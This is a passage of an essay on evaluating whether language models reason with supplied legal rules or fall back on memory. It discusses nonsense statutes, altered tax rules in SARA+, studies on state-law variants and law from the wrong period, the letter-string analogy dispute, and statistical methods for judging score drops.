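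GPT-3 had some prior knowledge of the code, but it was unreliable. Given the text of sections without their numbers, it identified eight of SARA's nine sections, compared with 13% of 530 sections drawn at random from all US federal statutes. Asked about section 152(d)(2)(A) without the text, it answered that the provision covers brothers and sisters, when it covers children and their descendants. When the prompt included the statute, GPT-3's best score on 100 yes-or-no cases was 71%, and the errors could have come from incorrect prior knowledge, bad reasoning or both.

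Blair-Stanek and colleagues wrote a program that generates statutes in the layout of the US Code. One statute defined a "rolang" as any soultratessly or any parkinse. Section 1001(b) defined a soultratessly as any oxideney or chastiles, and section 1001(c) defined a parkinse as any portle or frestes. The question was whether section 1001(b) applies to Alexis, who is a portle. It doesn't, because she is a rolang through section 1001(c), as a parkinse. GPT-3 set out all three definitions but wrongly answered that section 1001(b) applies to her.

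On statutes of this size, the model was right 78% of the time (guessing would give 50%). With more terms in each definition, or a third layer of definitions, it scored between 66% and 77%. In about 97% of its errors with nonsense words, the model said a section applied when it didn't. The correct answer to half the questions was no, so it must have got about half of those wrong and almost none of the others. The legal layout wasn't the cause, since rewriting the statutes as plain numbered sentences made almost no difference overall (6,562 right out of 9,000, compared with 6,537).

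The wording of the question was probably part of the problem, since GPT-3 may have taken "applicable" to mean something like "relevant". When the prompt began with two worked examples, its score on the simplest statutes rose from 78% to 100%, which suggests it could follow the definitions at least some of the time. But on the largest statutes, with three terms per definition and three layers, the examples raised its score only to 81%, so it had a real weakness as well. Seven wordings of the same question gave scores from 52% to 77%, and the lowest-scoring ones mentioned "rolang", a term that always applied to Alexis.

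GPT-3 is now several generations old, and nobody seems to have published a rerun of the nonsense-word test on newer models, though it would cost little. The nearest evidence comes from SARA. Kordjamshidi, Aslan and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoners or Translators?*, gave nearly all of its yes-or-no cases to twelve newer models, which scored between 83% and 95%. That is a large improvement on 71%, but some of it may be contamination, since SARA has been online since 2020. Dou, Brena and colleagues (2026), a group that includes Holzenberger and Van Durme, still describe reasoning with complex, context-specific rules as hard for language models. Their benchmark has 6,232 tasks on federal taxes, airline baggage, immigration and housing law, and most real rules of that kind are far messier than the definition of a rolang.

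A major advantage of nonsense statutes is their unlimited supply, since a program can write a thousand new ones the day before a test. But they have no discernible purpose, because nobody can guess why a legislature would care about portles. Text and purpose therefore can't conflict, no result can be absurd, and there is never a reason to read in an implied exception. A model could score 100% on them and still wrongly conclude that Fuller's passenger should be fined for dozing off at the station.

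### A lawn, a lorry and a brass band

To test purpose, the invented law has to be about things people understand. A parallel statute does this. It is an invented law, given in the prompt, that resembles a real one in structure but not in wording or setting. Here is a parallel to the park rule:

> 1. No person may bring a conveyance onto the cathedral lawn at Sennet.
> 2. A conveyance is anything with an engine that was built to carry people or goods, whether or not it still runs.
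> 3. The purpose of this law is to protect the turf from heavy loads.

The definition in clause 2 closes the escape route that Schauer noticed in Fuller's example, where a truck on a pedestal might no longer count as a vehicle. Four incidents go with the statute:

> - Some veterans mount a five-tonne army lorry on a low plinth on the lawn as a war memorial. Its engine no longer runs.
> - A student rides a light but very noisy moped across the lawn.
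> - A sculptor uses a crane in the street to lower a six-tonne block of granite onto the lawn.
> - A brass band stands on the lawn and plays marches for an hour.

The tester then writes a second version of the statute, changing only clause 3 so that the purpose is to keep the lawn quiet. The table shows how each incident relates to the words and to the two purposes.

| | Covered by the words | Defeats the turf purpose | Defeats the quiet purpose |
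|---|---|---|---|
| Memorial lorry | Yes | Yes | No |
| Noisy moped | Yes | No | Yes |
| Granite block | No | Yes | No |
| Brass band | No | No | Yes |

When clause 3 changes, a reader who follows only the words gives the same four answers as before, while one who follows only the purpose reverses all four. Most people would fall somewhere in between. The experiments on people showed that no single answer is right for the incidents where words and purpose conflict.

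The lorry under the turf version is different because the statute's words and purpose don't conflict. Fuller could use the memorial truck against Hart because it sat in the park without harming anybody's peace or safety. On the cathedral lawn, it does the harm the law is meant to prevent. Neither the words nor the purpose supports the veterans, so a model that allows the memorial is probably repeating Fuller's argument without checking whether it still works.

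A model that allows the lorry memorial might be following Fuller's published example, or it might just favour veterans. To find out which, the tester can replace the lorry with a five-tonne bus, mounted in memory of bus drivers who died in a flood. Fuller never wrote about a bus, so a model that allows only the lorry is more likely to be following his example. A model that allows both is probably favouring memorials to the dead in general.

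An ambulance would be a bad item here. It is heavy, so both the words and the purpose of the turf version would exclude it, and the reason for letting it in would come from a value outside the rule, as it did in *Kirby*.

The granite block tests something else, since the crane looks like a way to get around the word "conveyance". *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* cites earlier research in which language models distinguished breaking a rule outright from exploiting a loophole about as well as people did. A model that clears the sculptor may therefore have recognised that he was exploiting a loophole. The tester can check by asking, in a separate run, whether he defeated the aim of the law.

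This statute isn't as new as a nonsense one. Engel and McAdams included damaged lawns among the six purposes they tried for the park rule, and a model may recognise the army lorry at once. That familiarity is useful for this item, as it was for the inversions of *Riggs*.

### Majority, minority and hypothetical rules

U.S. states often answer the same legal question differently, so their laws provide ready-made variants of a rule. In *Using Differences in State Law to Test Whether LLMs Reason or Remember*, presented in 2026 at ICML, a machine-learning conference, Doyle and Tucker used these differences to vary how familiar a rule was. They used majority rules (adopted by most states), minority rules (adopted by only a few), and hypothetical rules (adopted by none). They assumed that the more states follow a rule, the more text about it a model has read.

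The test covered damages, hearsay (whether a court may consider evidence of what someone said outside court) and noncompete agreements (an employee's promise not to work for a rival). Each area had 8 to 12 sets of facts, written so that the choice of rule changed the outcome. The prompt asked the model to act as a legal expert answering an exam question, and its wording stayed the same throughout.

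The models did best on majority rules and worst on minority rules, with hypothetical rules in between. A model that simply applied whatever rule it was given would do equally well on all three. One that relied on familiarity alone would do best on majority rules and worst on hypothetical ones. The results fit neither pattern. The abstract gives the order without accuracy figures, so it doesn't show whether the gaps were large enough to matter to a lawyer.

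Doyle and Tucker conclude that a common rule may interfere with a less common one that it contradicts. This explains why the models did badly on the minority rules even though they had presumably read about them. But a hypothetical rule also contradicts the majority rule, so it isn't obvious why the majority rule should interfere with it less.

One answer may lie in how many outcomes a question has. Suppose an engineer promised not to join a rival for a year. Most states would enforce such a promise if it were reasonable, but California would not. Under an invented rule, the promise might be enforceable only if her old employer keeps paying half her salary. Because a court can only enforce the promise or refuse to, the invented rule must give the same result as one of the real rules on any given set of facts.

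Suppose a model wrongly applies the majority rule in a share i of cases and otherwise applies the stated rule correctly. Let s be the share of cases in which the stated rule happens to give the same result as the majority rule. Then

accuracy = 1 − i(1 − s)

If i is 30% and the minority rule always gives the opposite result from the majority rule, accuracy is 100% on the majority rule and 70% on the minority rule. If the invented rule agrees with the majority rule half the time, accuracy on it is 85%. With these made-up numbers, a single tendency to fall back on the majority rule is enough to produce the reported order. This explanation wouldn't work for damages if the three rules give three different sums.

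The minority rules may instead have been harder to apply. With only three areas of law, one complicated minority rule could lower the average a lot, and a rule that researchers invent for a test may well be tidier than one that developed in the courts. The wrong answers would help to settle this. If the models were falling back on the majority rule, their mistakes should match the results that rule gives, such as the sum awarded in a damages case, whereas mistakes caused by confusing rules should be more scattered.

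Doyle and Tucker also point out that hypothetical rules resist contamination and resemble the way law students are tested, which is true of the Franklin exam. Their results suggest that testers should also use real minority rules, since those seem to cause the most trouble.

### The law of the wrong period

A model can also apply a familiar law instead of the right one when the prompt contains neither. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?*, studied this in Chinese law, where a new Civil Code replaced a set of older statutes in January 2021. Courts generally apply the law in force when the events occurred. A judge hearing a dispute in 2023 over a guarantee signed in 2016 may therefore have to use the old law, although some new provisions can apply to earlier events.

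Huang and colleagues collected 51,956 civil judgments from 2022 to 2024, half decided under the old statutes and half under the new code. They tested nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on samples of these judgments. Each model received the facts and the plaintiff's claims and had to name the provisions that governed the case, in the right version. The score was the number of provisions that both the model and the court named, divided by the number that either named.

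All nine models scored above 70% on cases under the new code and below 25% on cases under the old statutes. Depending on the model, 69% to 94% of errors came from citing the new code where the old law governed, with every case weighted equally. The reverse error made up at most 14%.

Ignorance of the statutes doesn't explain the low scores on old-law cases. When Huang and colleagues showed the models a provision and asked whether it came from the new code or an older statute, the models were right 88% to 100% of the time. They also scored above 80% on questions about when each law applies. More reasoning didn't reliably improve the scores on old-law cases. Claude Opus 4.6 scored between 1% and 3% at every level of effort, while GPT-5.4 went from 2% without reasoning to 24% at high effort.

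A short reminder to consider when the events happened and whether the law applies retroactively helped much more, though it gave no rule for choosing. GPT-5.4 at high effort rose from 24% to 42%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro from about 14% to about 50%. Claude Opus 4.6 rose only to between 10% and 13%.

However, the comparison of reminders used only old-law cases. A hint about timing may suggest that the older law is the expected answer, and a model could switch to it without working out which law applies. That would raise its score on old-law cases and lower it on new-law cases, much as Yan and colleagues' advice to read literally made Gemini 2.0 Pro worse on unaltered problems. Testing new-law cases with the same reminder would show whether this had happened.

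The prompt doesn't state the old rule, so this isn't quite interference as defined earlier. The models had learned both laws and nearly always applied the current one. That is a sensible default for a chatbot, since most people who ask about the law want to know what it is now. The finding also comes from only one change of code in one legal system. Still, it gives testers a good reason to state in the prompt that the supplied statute governs the case. Otherwise, a model may apply real law because the prompt didn't make the task clear.

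### Altered tax rules

The prompt for SARA+, the dataset that Kordjamshidi and colleagues built from SARA, instructs the model to treat the supplied statute as complete and controlling, even where it differs from what the model learned in training. SARA+ is the most thorough attempt so far to combine a contamination estimate with altered law.

SARA comes with a translation of its statutes and cases into Prolog, a programming language based on facts and logical rules. A researcher can change an income or a threshold and rerun the program to get the new correct answer.

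Kordjamshidi and colleagues first estimated how much of SARA was in each model's training data, using the Data Contamination Quiz and the kappa formula described earlier. Their lower estimates ranged from 24.5% for GPT-4o to 90.5% for Gemini 3 Pro. These estimates are probably too high, because the reworded copies replace phrases such as "equal to $0" with "equivalent to $0", and a model trained on other tax prose could pick out the original wording without having been trained on SARA.

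They then made three kinds of change: altering numbers in the statutes, altering numbers in the cases by up to 30% either way, and paraphrasing the cases that need no calculation. Some sets combined new statutes with new cases. The table gives the percentage of yes-or-no claims needing a calculation that models got right when they answered directly from the text. SARA has 100 such claims.

| Model | Lower contamination estimate | Original | New case numbers | New rule numbers | Both new |
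|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 90.5 | 99 | 86 | 84 | 75 |
| GPT-5.2 | 67.1 | 96 | 83 | 83 | 70 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 60.2 | 95 | 83 | 84 | 85 |
| o4-mini | 56.6 | 97 | 85 | 85 | 79 |
| GPT-5.1 | 46.9 | 97 | 85 | 84 | 73 |
| GPT-4.1 | 30.8 | 80 | 82 | 81 | 84 |
| GPT-4o | 24.5 | 80 | 80 | 81 | 80 |
| GPT-5 | no estimate | 98 | 85 | 85 | 73 |
| o1 | no estimate | 98 | 85 | 85 | 84 |

GPT-5's score fell from 98% to 85% when either the cases or the rules changed, and to 73% when both did. Paraphrasing had little effect. GPT-5 scored 90% on the claims that involved no calculation both before and after paraphrasing, and none of the twelve models lost more than three points.

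The researchers also tried a method from *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning*, by Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme. In this method, the model only translates the case into Prolog, and a solver works out the answer. GPT-5 then scored 95% on all four sets in the table, and Gemini 3 Pro scored between 96% and 98%.

Kordjamshidi and colleagues conclude that contamination substantially inflates the scores of leading models, and that models are more dependable as translators than as reasoners. The second conclusion is well supported as practical advice for anyone who wants a correct tax bill. But the Prolog runs are weaker evidence of whether a model can follow a new law, because people had already coded the statutes and the solver applied them, so the model never had to use the new rule. On claims without calculation, where the solver had less to do, GPT-5 did worse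 with Prolog (81%) than without it (90%).

### Whether lost memory explains the fall

The claim about contamination is weaker than the drop from 98% to 85% suggests. Kordjamshidi and colleagues find a link between a model's contamination estimate and its score on SARA's original yes-or-no cases, and the correlation is about 0.70 across the nine models with both figures. Without GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, the oldest of the nine and the weakest on the test, it falls to about 0.30. Newer models tend to be trained on more text and to reason better, so such a link would appear even if memorization didn't raise their scores. The researchers accept that the link doesn't prove causation, which is why they built the altered sets.

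The models' scores on those sets are surprisingly close. With new rule numbers, all twelve scored between 80% and 85%, although the estimates run from 24.5% to 90.5%. The strong models each lost 10 to 15 points, but they had started higher, and GPT-5.1 lost as much as o4-mini despite a lower estimate. If memory had been holding the scores up, the models that remembered most should have fallen furthest. The shared ceiling near 85% seems more likely to come from the questions, perhaps because about 15 in every 100 claims were either very hard or wrongly marked.

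Some of the new claims would plausibly be harder because the researchers made the false claims for the altered cases by changing the correct tax by about 1% to 5%. A model that works out roughly what Alice owes can reject a claim that is far off, but it needs the exact sum to reject one that is 2% off. Whether the new claims are harder than the old ones therefore depends on how far off SARA's original false claims were, which is easy to check.

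A rough calculation shows how much arithmetic errors could lower a model's accuracy on the yes-or-no claims. Suppose a model calculates the tax exactly in a share e of cases and judges those claims correctly. In the other cases, suppose it rejects the claim, which is right about half the time because about half the claims are false. Its accuracy is then e + (1 − e)/2. When Kordjamshidi and colleagues asked for the tax itself on altered cases, GPT-5 got it exactly right 76% of the time, which predicts 88% accuracy on the yes-or-no claims. It scored 85%. For Gemini 3 Pro, the prediction is 87% and the score 86%, and for GPT-5.2 both are about 83%. The strongest models therefore did about as well as their arithmetic would allow, so their scores can be explained without assuming that the alterations made remembered answers useless.

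The calculation fails badly for GPT-4o, which got 10% of the sums right. It predicts a score of 55% on the claims, but GPT-4o scored 80%, so many of the claims can evidently be judged without working out the full tax. Difficulty can explain a fall of this size, but the calculation doesn't show that it did.

It also can't explain the results of the rule changes alone, because the researchers kept SARA's original claims for those tests and recalculated which were true. A small change to a tax rate might turn a true claim into a near miss, depending on which numbers changed.

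The answer key needs checking too. The researchers inspected the new rules by hand but only some of the new cases. Models that answer directly read the statute as text, while the key comes from the Prolog version. If a number differed between the two, a model that read the text correctly would be marked wrong. The steady Prolog scores don't rule out such a mismatch, because the solver runs on the same program that produced the key.

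The column for both changes makes this worry more serious. Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the three GPT-5 models had the five lowest scores there, between 70% and 75%, while GPT-4o scored 80%. But when asked to calculate the tax due under the same two changes, those five did best, with 62% to 74% exactly right (o1 tied with the lowest of them), and GPT-4o got only 15%. It is hard to see why the models that are best at calculating the tax should be worst at judging claims that depend on a calculation. Contamination doesn't explain it, since Claude Opus 4 has a higher contamination estimate than GPT-5.1 and scored 85% on the claims. Someone should check the claims that all five got wrong, using a calculator and the text of the statute.

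The questions that ask for a sum are better evidence about memory, because a model can't reach the right figure under a new rule by remembering the old one. On these questions, the twelve models averaged 58% with the original cases and rules, 53% with new cases, 56% with new rules and 50% with both. Changing the law alone lowered their average by about two points, a smaller drop than in the solver runs, which fell from 83% to about 80%. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini did better under the new rules.

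Claude Opus 4 was the exception. It got 49% of the sums right under the real rules and 30% under the altered ones, while new case numbers made no difference. One would expect this if the model kept using the tax code it had memorized instead of the one in the prompt. The data are public, so anyone can test this by calculating what each taxpayer would owe under the real code and counting how many of the model's wrong answers match.

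## What a lower score on a variant shows

Claude Opus 4 may have struggled with the altered tax rules because it remembered the real ones, but a lower score on a variant can have many other causes. Testers who read it as a sign of memorisation usually rely on an argument from *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), in which Wu and colleagues gave GPT-4 and three other models familiar tasks under unfamiliar conditions. The argument is that a model with a general method should do about as well as before, while one whose method suits only the usual conditions should do worse. The models beat chance on most of the altered tasks but did worse than on the usual versions, and Wu and colleagues concluded that part of the models' skill did not transfer.

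The argument holds only if the altered task is as hard as the original and the tester has marked it correctly, and neither is safe to assume with legal cases.

### What else can lower a score

The variant may be harder than the original. Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2024) point out in *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks* that people reason more reliably when the content of a problem supports the logically correct answer. Most readers would probably find it easier to apply a statute that disinherits murderers than one that rewards them, even if both were equally clear. A model that does worse on the second statute may have the same difficulty.

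The control is to give both versions to people. Suppose a model falls from 90% on the originals to 75% on the variants, while people fall from 88% to 80%. Then

excess fall = (90 − 75) − (88 − 80) = 15 − 8 = 7 points

So only 7 points of the model's 15-point drop need an explanation that doesn't apply to people. The people tested should not know the original cases. If they are lawyers who studied *Riggs*, some of their drop could come from no longer being able to answer from memory, and subtracting that part would hide the same effect in the model.

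In *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Lewis and Mitchell (2024) gave GPT-4 and 240 people 18 problems in which they had to pick which of two stories had the same pattern of causes as a third. The right story often resembled the third one, sentence by sentence, so Lewis and Mitchell also wrote paraphrases that removed the resemblance. GPT-4 saw each problem twice, once with the stories in each order. It got 31 of 36 right on the originals and 26 on the paraphrases, a drop of 13.9 percentage points. People dropped 8.5 points, from 78.3% to 69.9%, so GPT-4 dropped only about 5 points more than people did.

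Odd wording can also lower a score, because invented place names, stiff clauses and faulty citations can confuse a model that would handle the same facts in ordinary prose. To control for this, the tester can rewrite the original in the same odd style and compare the variant with that version. The tester can also ask the model, in a separate run, a simple reading question about the prompt, such as who may change an entry in the pasture register. If the model can't answer, its verdict is weak evidence of how well it reasons about law.

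A writer can also change the law or its purpose by accident. Suppose a tester rewrites *Kirby* so that the sheriff stops an ambulance instead of a mail boat, under a law against delaying ambulances. Delaying the mail is far less serious than delaying an ambulance, which can kill the patient. The case for excusing the sheriff is therefore much weaker, and a model that convicts him may have reasoned well. The blind check by lawyers described earlier can catch this mistake, and so can ratings from ordinary readers, which revealed the unplanned shift in the new park-rule vignettes.

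The variant's answer key may be wrong. Xie and colleagues avoided this by having a program solve every altered knights-and-knaves puzzle. Only about 30% of the eight-person puzzles their program generates at random have exactly one solution, so somebody who changed a statement by hand could easily produce a puzzle with several answers or none.

Errors in the key also do the most damage to the best models. Suppose every question has two possible answers, a model is right in a share a of cases, and the key is wrong in a share w of the variants. The model loses credit when it is right and the key is wrong, and gains credit when both are wrong. Its score therefore falls by

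w × a − w × (1 − a) = w(2a − 1)

If 10% of the answer key is wrong, a model that is right 95% of the time loses 9 points, while one that is right 60% of the time loses only 2. A tester seeing this might well conclude that the stronger model had memorised more. No program can solve most legal cases, so at least two lawyers should answer the variants without seeing the key. They should also recheck any item on which the strongest models agree with one another but not with the key. The doubtful SARA+ claims still need this recheck.

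### Whether the fall is just chance

Suppose a tester has 40 pairs, each with an original and a variant. A model gets 36 originals and 30 variants right, so its score falls from 90% to 75%. In eight pairs it got the original right and the variant wrong, and in two it did the reverse. In the other 30, it got both right or both wrong.

McNemar's test uses only the ten pairs that changed. If the variants made no difference, each of those pairs would be equally likely to be a loss or a gain, like the toss of a coin. There are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, ways for ten tosses to fall. One has no gains, ten have one gain and 45 have two, which makes 56 ways to get a split at least as bad as eight to two. Doubling this covers splits that are equally lopsided in the other direction:

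p = 2 × 56 / 1,024 ≈ 0.11

About one test in nine would therefore give a split this uneven even if the variants made no difference, so the fall of 15 points may be chance. The z formula used for Arvin's renamed cases gives 1.9, which looks closer to significant, but the approximation is poor with so few changed answers. With twice as many pairs and the same proportions (16 lost and four gained), the exact p-value would be about 0.01.

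The same test shows that Lewis and Mitchell could learn little from 18 stories. GPT-4 got five fewer answers right. Even if it had lost five and gained none, which would be the strongest possible evidence, the p-value would be 2 / 2⁵, or about 0.06. The real evidence is weaker because each story counts twice. Lewis and Mitchell warn that 18 stories are too few to settle whether GPT-4's score fell more than people's did.

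Asking about the same few cases hundreds of times wouldn't fix this, because they might still be unusual cases.

### The dispute over altered alphabets

Researchers have argued at length about what a lower score means on letter-string analogies, a type of puzzle that involves no law. The solver sees one string of letters change and makes the matching change to another. If a b c d becomes a b c e, most people turn i j k l into i j k m. In 2023 Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported that GPT-3 did better on most types of these problems than a group of undergraduates did on average. They concluded that GPT-3 had developed a general ability to reason by analogy.

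Damian Hodel and Jevin West argued in *Response* (2023) that GPT-3 might be reproducing answers from its training data. They tested it with a shuffled alphabet, where memorized answers should not help, and it did much worse than people.

Lewis and Mitchell applied the same idea more systematically in *Using Counterfactual Tasks to Evaluate the Generality of Analogical Reasoning* (2024). They moved 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters to new places in the alphabet, or replaced the letters with symbols, and printed the new alphabet in every prompt. Across all the alphabets, people got 75% of the simplest problems right, GPT-3 got 49%, GPT-4 got 45% and GPT-3.5 got 35%. People did about equally well on every alphabet, while the models did worse on the altered ones and worst of all on symbols. Lewis and Mitchell concluded that the models lacked the generality of human analogy-making.

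Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2025), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, proposed that the difficulty was counting. They argued that working with a shuffled alphabet requires finding each letter's position in the list, which language models do badly. They used one fully shuffled alphabet, and in half of their problems the letters moved two places instead of one. GPT-4 got 21.7% right. When it could write and run code, it did about as well as people (p = 0.92). It used the code only to look up the letters' positions, and nobody had told it to do so.

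In Webb, Holyoak and Lu's 2024 preprint of the same paper, GPT-4 with code got 70 of 120 problems right, or 58%. With so few problems, the margin of error is about nine points either way, so GPT-4 with code may have been somewhat better or worse than people without the test detecting the difference.

The reply includes some good controls. The version of GPT-4 that could run code scored only 22.5% when Webb and colleagues told it not to run any, so the improvement came from the code, not from another difference between the two versions. Letting GPT-4 reason in words first helped, but less than code did. The training data ended in December 2023, four months after Hodel and West published their problems, so the model could have seen them. Webb and colleagues therefore tried a new alphabet and got nearly the same results. An older version of GPT-4, whose training data ended before the problems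 were published, did about as badly without code as the newer one.

They also asked GPT-4 how far apart two letters were in the shuffled alphabet, and it was right only 10.8% of the time. When Lewis and Mitchell checked that the models could read their alphabets, GPT-4 almost always named the next letter correctly, and it named the previous letter correctly at least 93% of the time, even when the letters had moved. Both results can be true, because you can point to the next item in a list without being able to say how many places separate two others.

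The dispute then depends on whether the puzzles require counting. Lewis and Mitchell say they don't, because to turn p d i c into the matching string, a solver needs to know what comes after c, not that c is the 24th letter. This is convincing for problems where letters move one place, since GPT-4 could name the next letter when asked, but less convincing where they move two. In one type of two-place problem, GPT-4 with code got nine out of ten wrong. In those nine, it assumed a gap of one instead of using the code to measure the gap. It did measure the gap in the problem it got right.

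Lewis and Mitchell also object that the code turns a strange problem into a familiar one. Once letters become positions, GPT-4 only has to detect that 5 6 7 8 became 5 6 7 9 and make the same change to 21 22 23 24. The preprint's error counts partly support this objection. GPT-4 with code got 64 of 80 problems right in the four problem types suited to number patterns, but only 6 of 40 in the other two, which involve repairing or sorting a sequence. Webb and colleagues respond that people also solve strange problems by turning them into familiar ones, and that GPT-4 did this without help. They add that its successes and failures across the problem types roughly matched people's.

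The reply showed that GPT-4 with a code tool could solve problems in an alphabet it had never seen, so stored answers can't explain those successes. It also showed that the 21.7% score was not good evidence that GPT-4 didn't understand the analogy at all. It didn't show that counting was the only obstacle, because the code both removed the counting and supplied a familiar format. A tester could test these separately by listing the neighbours in the prompt ("after b comes f, after f comes z") and leaving out the numbers. If GPT-4 still failed, counting would be a poor explanation of the low score.

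Later work hasn't settled the question. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Analogy Solving Like Children Can?* (2026) found that children and adults easily moved from the Latin alphabet to Greek letters and symbols, while the models did not. But a child can run a finger along a list and a model can't, so difficulty with counting could still explain the models' failures. *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models* (2025) searched Llama-3.1 70B for a representation of "next" that it used both for ordinary lists and for these puzzles. The model seemed to lack one, which favours Lewis and Mitchell, though the paper notes that differences between the tasks might explain the absence.

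Legal variants can contain hidden tasks of the same kind. If a variant about a filing deadline requires the model to count 45 days from 17 January, a wrong verdict may result from miscounting the days rather than misapplying the law. The tester can state the end date in the variant and see whether the score recovers.

### When the score does not fall

A steady score on one variant can also mislead, because the model may still fail on another. Lewis and Mitchell also tested number puzzles in which the solver fills the gap in a three-by-three grid. GPT-4 got 81% right with digits and 79% when symbols replaced the digits. Those scores alone would suggest that it was robust. But when Lewis and Mitchell moved the gap from its usual place in the bottom right corner, GPT-4's score fell to 48%, while people's scores rose from 72% to 77%. GPT-4 could say where the gap was in all nine positions, so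 it had understood the layout.

When a steady score on a variant of a legal case is misleading, the most likely reason is that the variant still fits the template, as a renamed *Kirby* does. A model that always excuses an officer who arrests a mail carrier will score 100% on both the original and the renamed version. A correct answer to a variant is evidence against template matching only if the template gives the wrong answer for that variant.

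Two effects can also cancel out and leave the score unchanged. A model might lose ten points because it no longer recognises the case and gain ten because the new version is clearer. A human baseline would show that the variant was easier. In a small test, an unchanged score is weak evidence of stability. If a model answers five of 40 pairs correctly only in the original and another five only in the variant, its score stays the same, but the margin of error is about 15 points either way.

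### A crossed test on Kirby

A better test of *Kirby* varies three things, giving eight combinations. The wording is either close to the famous case or newly written. The sheriff either has a genuine murder warrant, which justifies an exception to the mail law, or uses a false one as a pretext for stopping the mail. The law is either the familiar one or an invented one that requires the opposite result.

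The familiar law says:

> It is a crime knowingly to delay the mail or its carrier.

This leaves out the word "wilfully", which gave Field a way to acquit the sheriff without an implied exception. The invented law says:

> 1. An officer with a warrant for a mail carrier must serve it at a mail depot, where guards will hold the carrier. An officer who serves a warrant anywhere else is guilty of delaying the mail, even if the carrier is charged with murder.
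> 2. An officer who stops the mail without a warrant is not guilty under this law. A postal tribunal hears these cases and can dismiss the officer.

The depot guards and the tribunal are included so that the results don't seem absurd. Without them, a judge might reasonably read an exception into the law for the honest sheriff, or refuse to let the dishonest one go. The prompt should also state that this law is complete and governs the case.

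The version with familiar wording and a genuine warrant could read:

> A grand jury indicts Harlan, a mail carrier, for murder, and a judge issues a warrant. Sheriff Dunn and his posse board the steamboat on which Harlan is carrying the mail and arrest him, using no more force than they need. The mail arrives late.

In the pretext version, no court has charged Harlan with anything. Dunn wants to delay a rival's letter, so he claims to have a murder warrant and takes Harlan off the boat. This avoids the legal doubt about the earlier inversion, where the sheriff had a valid warrant but a corrupt motive.

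A newly written version with a genuine warrant could read:

> Two county officers wait at a mountain pass for the evening post van. Prosecutors have charged the driver with killing her neighbour, and the officers have a judge's warrant for her. They take her away, and the parcels sit at the roadside until morning.

The table shows which combinations each explanation predicts a model will get right.

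| Law | Wording | Warrant | Right verdict | Verbatim recall | Template matching | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | Familiar | Genuine | Not guilty | Right | Right | Right |
| Familiar | Familiar | Pretext | Guilty | Wrong | Wrong | Right |
| Familiar | New | Genuine | Not guilty | Guess | Right | Right |
| Familiar | New | Pretext | Guilty | Guess | Wrong | Right |
| Invented | Familiar | Genuine | Guilty | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
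| Invented | Familiar | Pretext | Not guilty | Right | Right | Wrong |
| Invented | New | Genuine | Guilty | Guess | Wrong | Wrong |
| Invented | New | Pretext | Not guilty | Guess | Right | Wrong |

A model that depends on verbatim recall repeats "not guilty" whenever the wording is familiar and guesses otherwise. A model that matches templates answers "not guilty" every time an officer arrests a mail carrier. Both answer "not guilty" for the dishonest sheriff under the invented law, which happens to be right. A model affected by interference distinguishes the genuine warrant from the pretext but keeps applying the familiar law, so it gets all four cases under the invented law wrong. A model with rule-application competence gets all eight cases right.

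Recall, template matching, interference and coin tossing would each give an average score of 50%, so only the pattern of results across the eight cases can distinguish them.

A model that reads every law literally would produce another pattern. It would convict the honest sheriff under the familiar law, because he knew he was delaying the mail, and get the other six cases right. Its one error would come from reading the law without implied exceptions, an approach Gray would have recognised, and not from memory.

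The invented law is longer than the familiar one, so a model might fail on it because it is harder to follow. With only two possible verdicts, a model that can't follow the law will tend to guess and score about 50%, while complete interference gives 0%. A score well below 50% under the invented law is therefore hard to explain by difficulty alone. A score of 70% could come from either difficulty or interference. To tell which, the tester would need the earlier check for interference, which moves the rule to a setting with no famous rival.

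The eight answers do not distinguish between some explanations. For example, a model that always sides with the police would give the same answers as one that matches the *Kirby* template. Adding a few cases in which an officer plainly breaks an unrelated law, such as by stealing from a prisoner, would tell the two apart.

The tester should write perhaps ten stories for each of the eight combinations and have lawyers check them. With only one story for each, a model that guesses would get all eight right just once in 256 tries, but a single strange detail in a story could still decide a result.

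### Scoring cases that divide lawyers

The crossed test works only if every combination has a right answer. Hart's bicycle question doesn't have one, and lawyers can still defend Gray's dissent in *Riggs*. If a tester picks one outcome and marks everything else wrong, the score will partly measure whether the model shares the tester's opinion.

This can matter a lot in letter-string problems, which also have no single correct answer. If a b c d becomes a b c e, someone could turn i j k l into i j k e by reasoning that the last letter always becomes e. Lewis and Mitchell found that 39% of people's supposed errors followed a valid alternative rule like this, compared with 22% of GPT-4's. In Webb and colleagues' preprint, 23 of the 50 errors GPT-4 made with code followed such a rule. Counting these as acceptable would raise its score from 58% to 78%.

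Agreement with people isn't a reliable standard for contested cases either. In *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models*, the revised version of their park-rule study, Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan (2026) argue that such agreement is neither necessary nor sufficient for competence. A model could match people by copying them, or differ from them for a good reason.

A tester can instead measure whether answers respond to relevant changes and stay the same after irrelevant ones, without deciding who should win. Lawyers who disagree about a verdict often agree about which side a fact favors. Earl and Gray disagreed about who should get Elmer's farm, but neither would have said that an innocent grandson had a weaker claim than a murderer. So before the test, the tester asks lawyers who disagree about the verdict which changes should matter and which side each one should favor.

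Suppose a park bans vehicles and a cyclist wants to ride in it. The case for excluding the cyclist is stronger if the rule is meant to protect pedestrians than if it is meant to keep the park quiet. The cyclist's name shouldn't affect the answer. The invented results below show how often each of three models excludes the cyclist over many runs.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
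| Rule protects people on foot | 80% | 95% | 60% |
| Rule keeps the park quiet | 35% | 94% | 20% |
| Rule protects people on foot, cyclist renamed | 78% | 95% | 25% |
| Response to the purpose | 45 points | 1 point | 40 points |
| Change after renaming | 2 points | 0 points | 35 points |

Model A responds to the purpose but not to the name. Model C responds to the purpose almost as strongly, but it also responds to the name, so its response to the purpose means little. Model B is perfectly stable because it hardly responds to anything. The tester needs both numbers, since ranking the models by stability alone would put Model B first.

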